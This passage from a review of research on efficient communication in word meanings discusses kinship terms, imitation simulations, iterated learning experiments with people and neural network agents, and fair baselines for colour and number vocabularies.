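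*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the account to names for containers and animals, and finds that a sequence of optimal vocabularies captures aspects of the hierarchy of animal categories. Other studies have applied the account to pronouns, words like "here" and "there", and markers of tense. *An Efficient Communication Analysis of Modal Typology* applies it to words like "must" and "may", and measures complexity by the length of a rule. Across 27 languages, the vocabularies for these modal words came closer to the best trade-off than artificial ones did.

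Kinship terms show how little closeness to the curve can sometimes mean. Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, point out that people don't mistake their mothers for their nephews. Without perceptual uncertainty, the meaning $M$ and the state $U$ are the same thing. If $C$ is the complexity of the vocabulary, and $H(U)$ is the listener's uncertainty before hearing a word, the uncertainty that remains afterwards is

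$$L=H(U)-C$$

for every vocabulary, provided the listener interprets words as well as possible. Each extra bit of complexity removes exactly one bit of uncertainty. A language with a single word for mothers and nephews would therefore lie exactly on the curve, along with English, Vietnamese and every other language.

Le and colleagues use text in English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese to estimate how often speakers of each language mention each relative, and they vary how well listeners interpret the words. By their measure, a vocabulary falls short of the optimum only if listeners misjudge how speakers use it. The measure can show whether two people understand each other's words, but not whether the words group relatives sensibly.

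### Populations that copy each other

Imel and colleagues used simulations to test whether imprecise imitation could be enough to make languages efficient. In this process, which Franke and Correia modelled, people copy successful speakers but sometimes mistake one state for a similar one. The states are the numbers from 0 to 99, all equally common, and there are 100 words. People perceive the right number about 40 per cent of the time and otherwise usually perceive one within two of it. They play a similarity game, and the researchers tried 100 values for how steeply errors reduce the payoff. They ran each value from eight random starting points, for a total of 800 runs of up to 100,000 steps.

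Populations ended near the curve even though the payoff didn't penalise complexity. Games that punished errors more severely produced more complex and more accurate vocabularies. Imel and colleagues suggest that imprecise copying blurs the boundaries between words, which lowers complexity as a side effect. If so, a vocabulary can look as if its speakers were trying to keep it simple when none of them is. This possibility weakens the argument that efficient colour words show a real pressure to limit information.

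With 100 words for 100 numbers, no two numbers need to share a word. Knowing one of 100 equally likely numbers exactly would take 6.64 bits, but blurred perception removes about two, which leaves a maximum accuracy of 4.61 bits. No population reached 4 bits, which is enough to tell apart 16 equally likely groups of numbers, while 4.61 bits is enough for about 24. When the payoff strongly rewarded exactness, a separate word for each number would have been best, but imitation didn't lead there, because people who confuse neighbouring numbers keep giving them the same words. Populations also fell further short of the optimum as the demand for precision rose.

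Imel and colleagues' comparisons are less impressive than they look. Their populations developed far more efficient vocabularies than a version of Nowak and Krakauer's model did. But that version had 20 individuals and ran for 100 generations, and it rewarded only exact guesses, so nothing encouraged similar numbers to share a word. They also compared the evolved vocabularies with versions in which they had randomly shuffled which numbers went with which words, but any vocabulary that groups neighbouring numbers should beat most of its shuffled versions.

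The number line is also an artificial test. Imel and colleagues say that a proper model of number words would need realistic frequencies, measured similarities between quantities, and rules for building large numbers from small ones, though preliminary runs with unequal frequencies gave similar results. Imel and colleagues calculated accuracy for an ideal listener, not for the listeners who evolved in the simulations.

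### Human learners and artificial ones

In *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression*, Imel, Culbertson and colleagues (2025) looked for the same tendency in people. They reanalysed two experiments in which each participant learned part of an artificial vocabulary and then named every item. The next participant learned from a sample of those names. Participants never used the words to communicate.

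The first experiment used the 330 colour chips and two to six invented words. Its main chains started from random vocabularies and ran for 13 generations. The second experiment used four invented words and 64 circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line. Each participant learned names for half of the circles. Each of the 12 chains ended when two participants in a row produced the same vocabulary, which took 11 to 35 generations.

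In both experiments, the vocabularies moved towards the curve without quite reaching it. In all but two chains from each experiment, the final vocabulary was more efficient than all 1,000 scrambled versions of itself. Most of the circle chains settled on words that distinguished angles and ignored size. Two chains lost every distinction, and these count as efficient only because a vocabulary that makes no distinctions is as simple as possible.

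This suggests that learning alone can push vocabularies towards efficiency, which is surprising because we might expect learners with no need to communicate to prefer one word for everything. Imel, Culbertson and colleagues acknowledge that the result could be an artefact of the design, which may have kept participants from settling on one word by giving them several to learn. The colour participants also knew the colour words of their own languages. The circles avoid this problem, but the researchers chose how much weight to give angle after seeing which values fitted the chains best. They reply that they kept the weight fixed across generations, so it can't explain why later vocabularies are more efficient than earlier ones. Participants named each item only once, so the experiments don't show whether any individual's boundaries were gradual.

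Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained networks to play a colour-discrimination game, and the resulting vocabularies closely resembled human ones in complexity and accuracy. The resemblance depended on the networks using discrete signals, and Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour words don't require any specifically human biology. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* describes agents that are rewarded in training for task success and informative signals, and penalised for complexity. These agents see colours in a space built to match human perception, so some of the resemblance between their vocabularies and human ones comes from the input. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient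 color naming systems* (2023), artificial learners that both communicate and teach successors end up with more human-like colour vocabularies than learners that do only one of these.

### Choosing fair rivals

Real colour vocabularies might lie near the curve only because almost any sensible vocabulary would. To test this, Zaslavsky and colleagues rotated each language's categories around the colour circle, making 39 variants with the same arrangement of categories in different places. In 93 per cent of the languages, the real vocabulary was more efficient than all of its variants, and in the rest it was more efficient than most of them.

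Rotation is a much better test than scrambling because a rotated vocabulary still gives similar colours the same name. It does worse than the real vocabulary only because its boundaries fall in less useful places. A scrambled vocabulary may use one word for a few unrelated reds, greens and browns, so a learner who simply gives similar things the same name will do better.

There is also some direct evidence that efficiency is more than convexity, the property that each word covers one unbroken region without dents. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* describes a 2026 study by Imel and Zaslavsky in which efficiency was better than convexity at telling real colour vocabularies from hypothetical ones, and convexity added little. But in 2025 Koshevoy and Szymanik, who measured the best trade-off differently, found that convexity predicted closeness to it better than either complexity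 or accuracy did alone.

Number words show how much our assessment of real vocabularies depends on the alternatives we compare them with. English and many other languages can name every whole number exactly over a large range, so their number systems are equally accurate. Researchers therefore compare them by how many basic words they have and how long the names for numbers are. Real systems do well on this trade-off, but it has been harder to show that unnatural systems do badly. Prasertsom and colleagues argue that the comparison leaves out how regular a system is, and that including regularity better separates real systems from invented ones.

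Even when real vocabularies are compared with fair alternatives, a close fit doesn't identify the cause. Efficient vocabularies also tend to be simple and easy to learn, so the same colour words could result from a need to communicate, a preference among learners, or imprecise copying. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* recommends removing one possible cause at a time. People could learn a new vocabulary, use it with a partner, and then teach it to someone else, while researchers measure what each step changes. Smith and Culbertson have done something like this for the markers that distinguish subjects from objects. Participants developed an efficient system only when they had to communicate with it, and learning alone was not enough.
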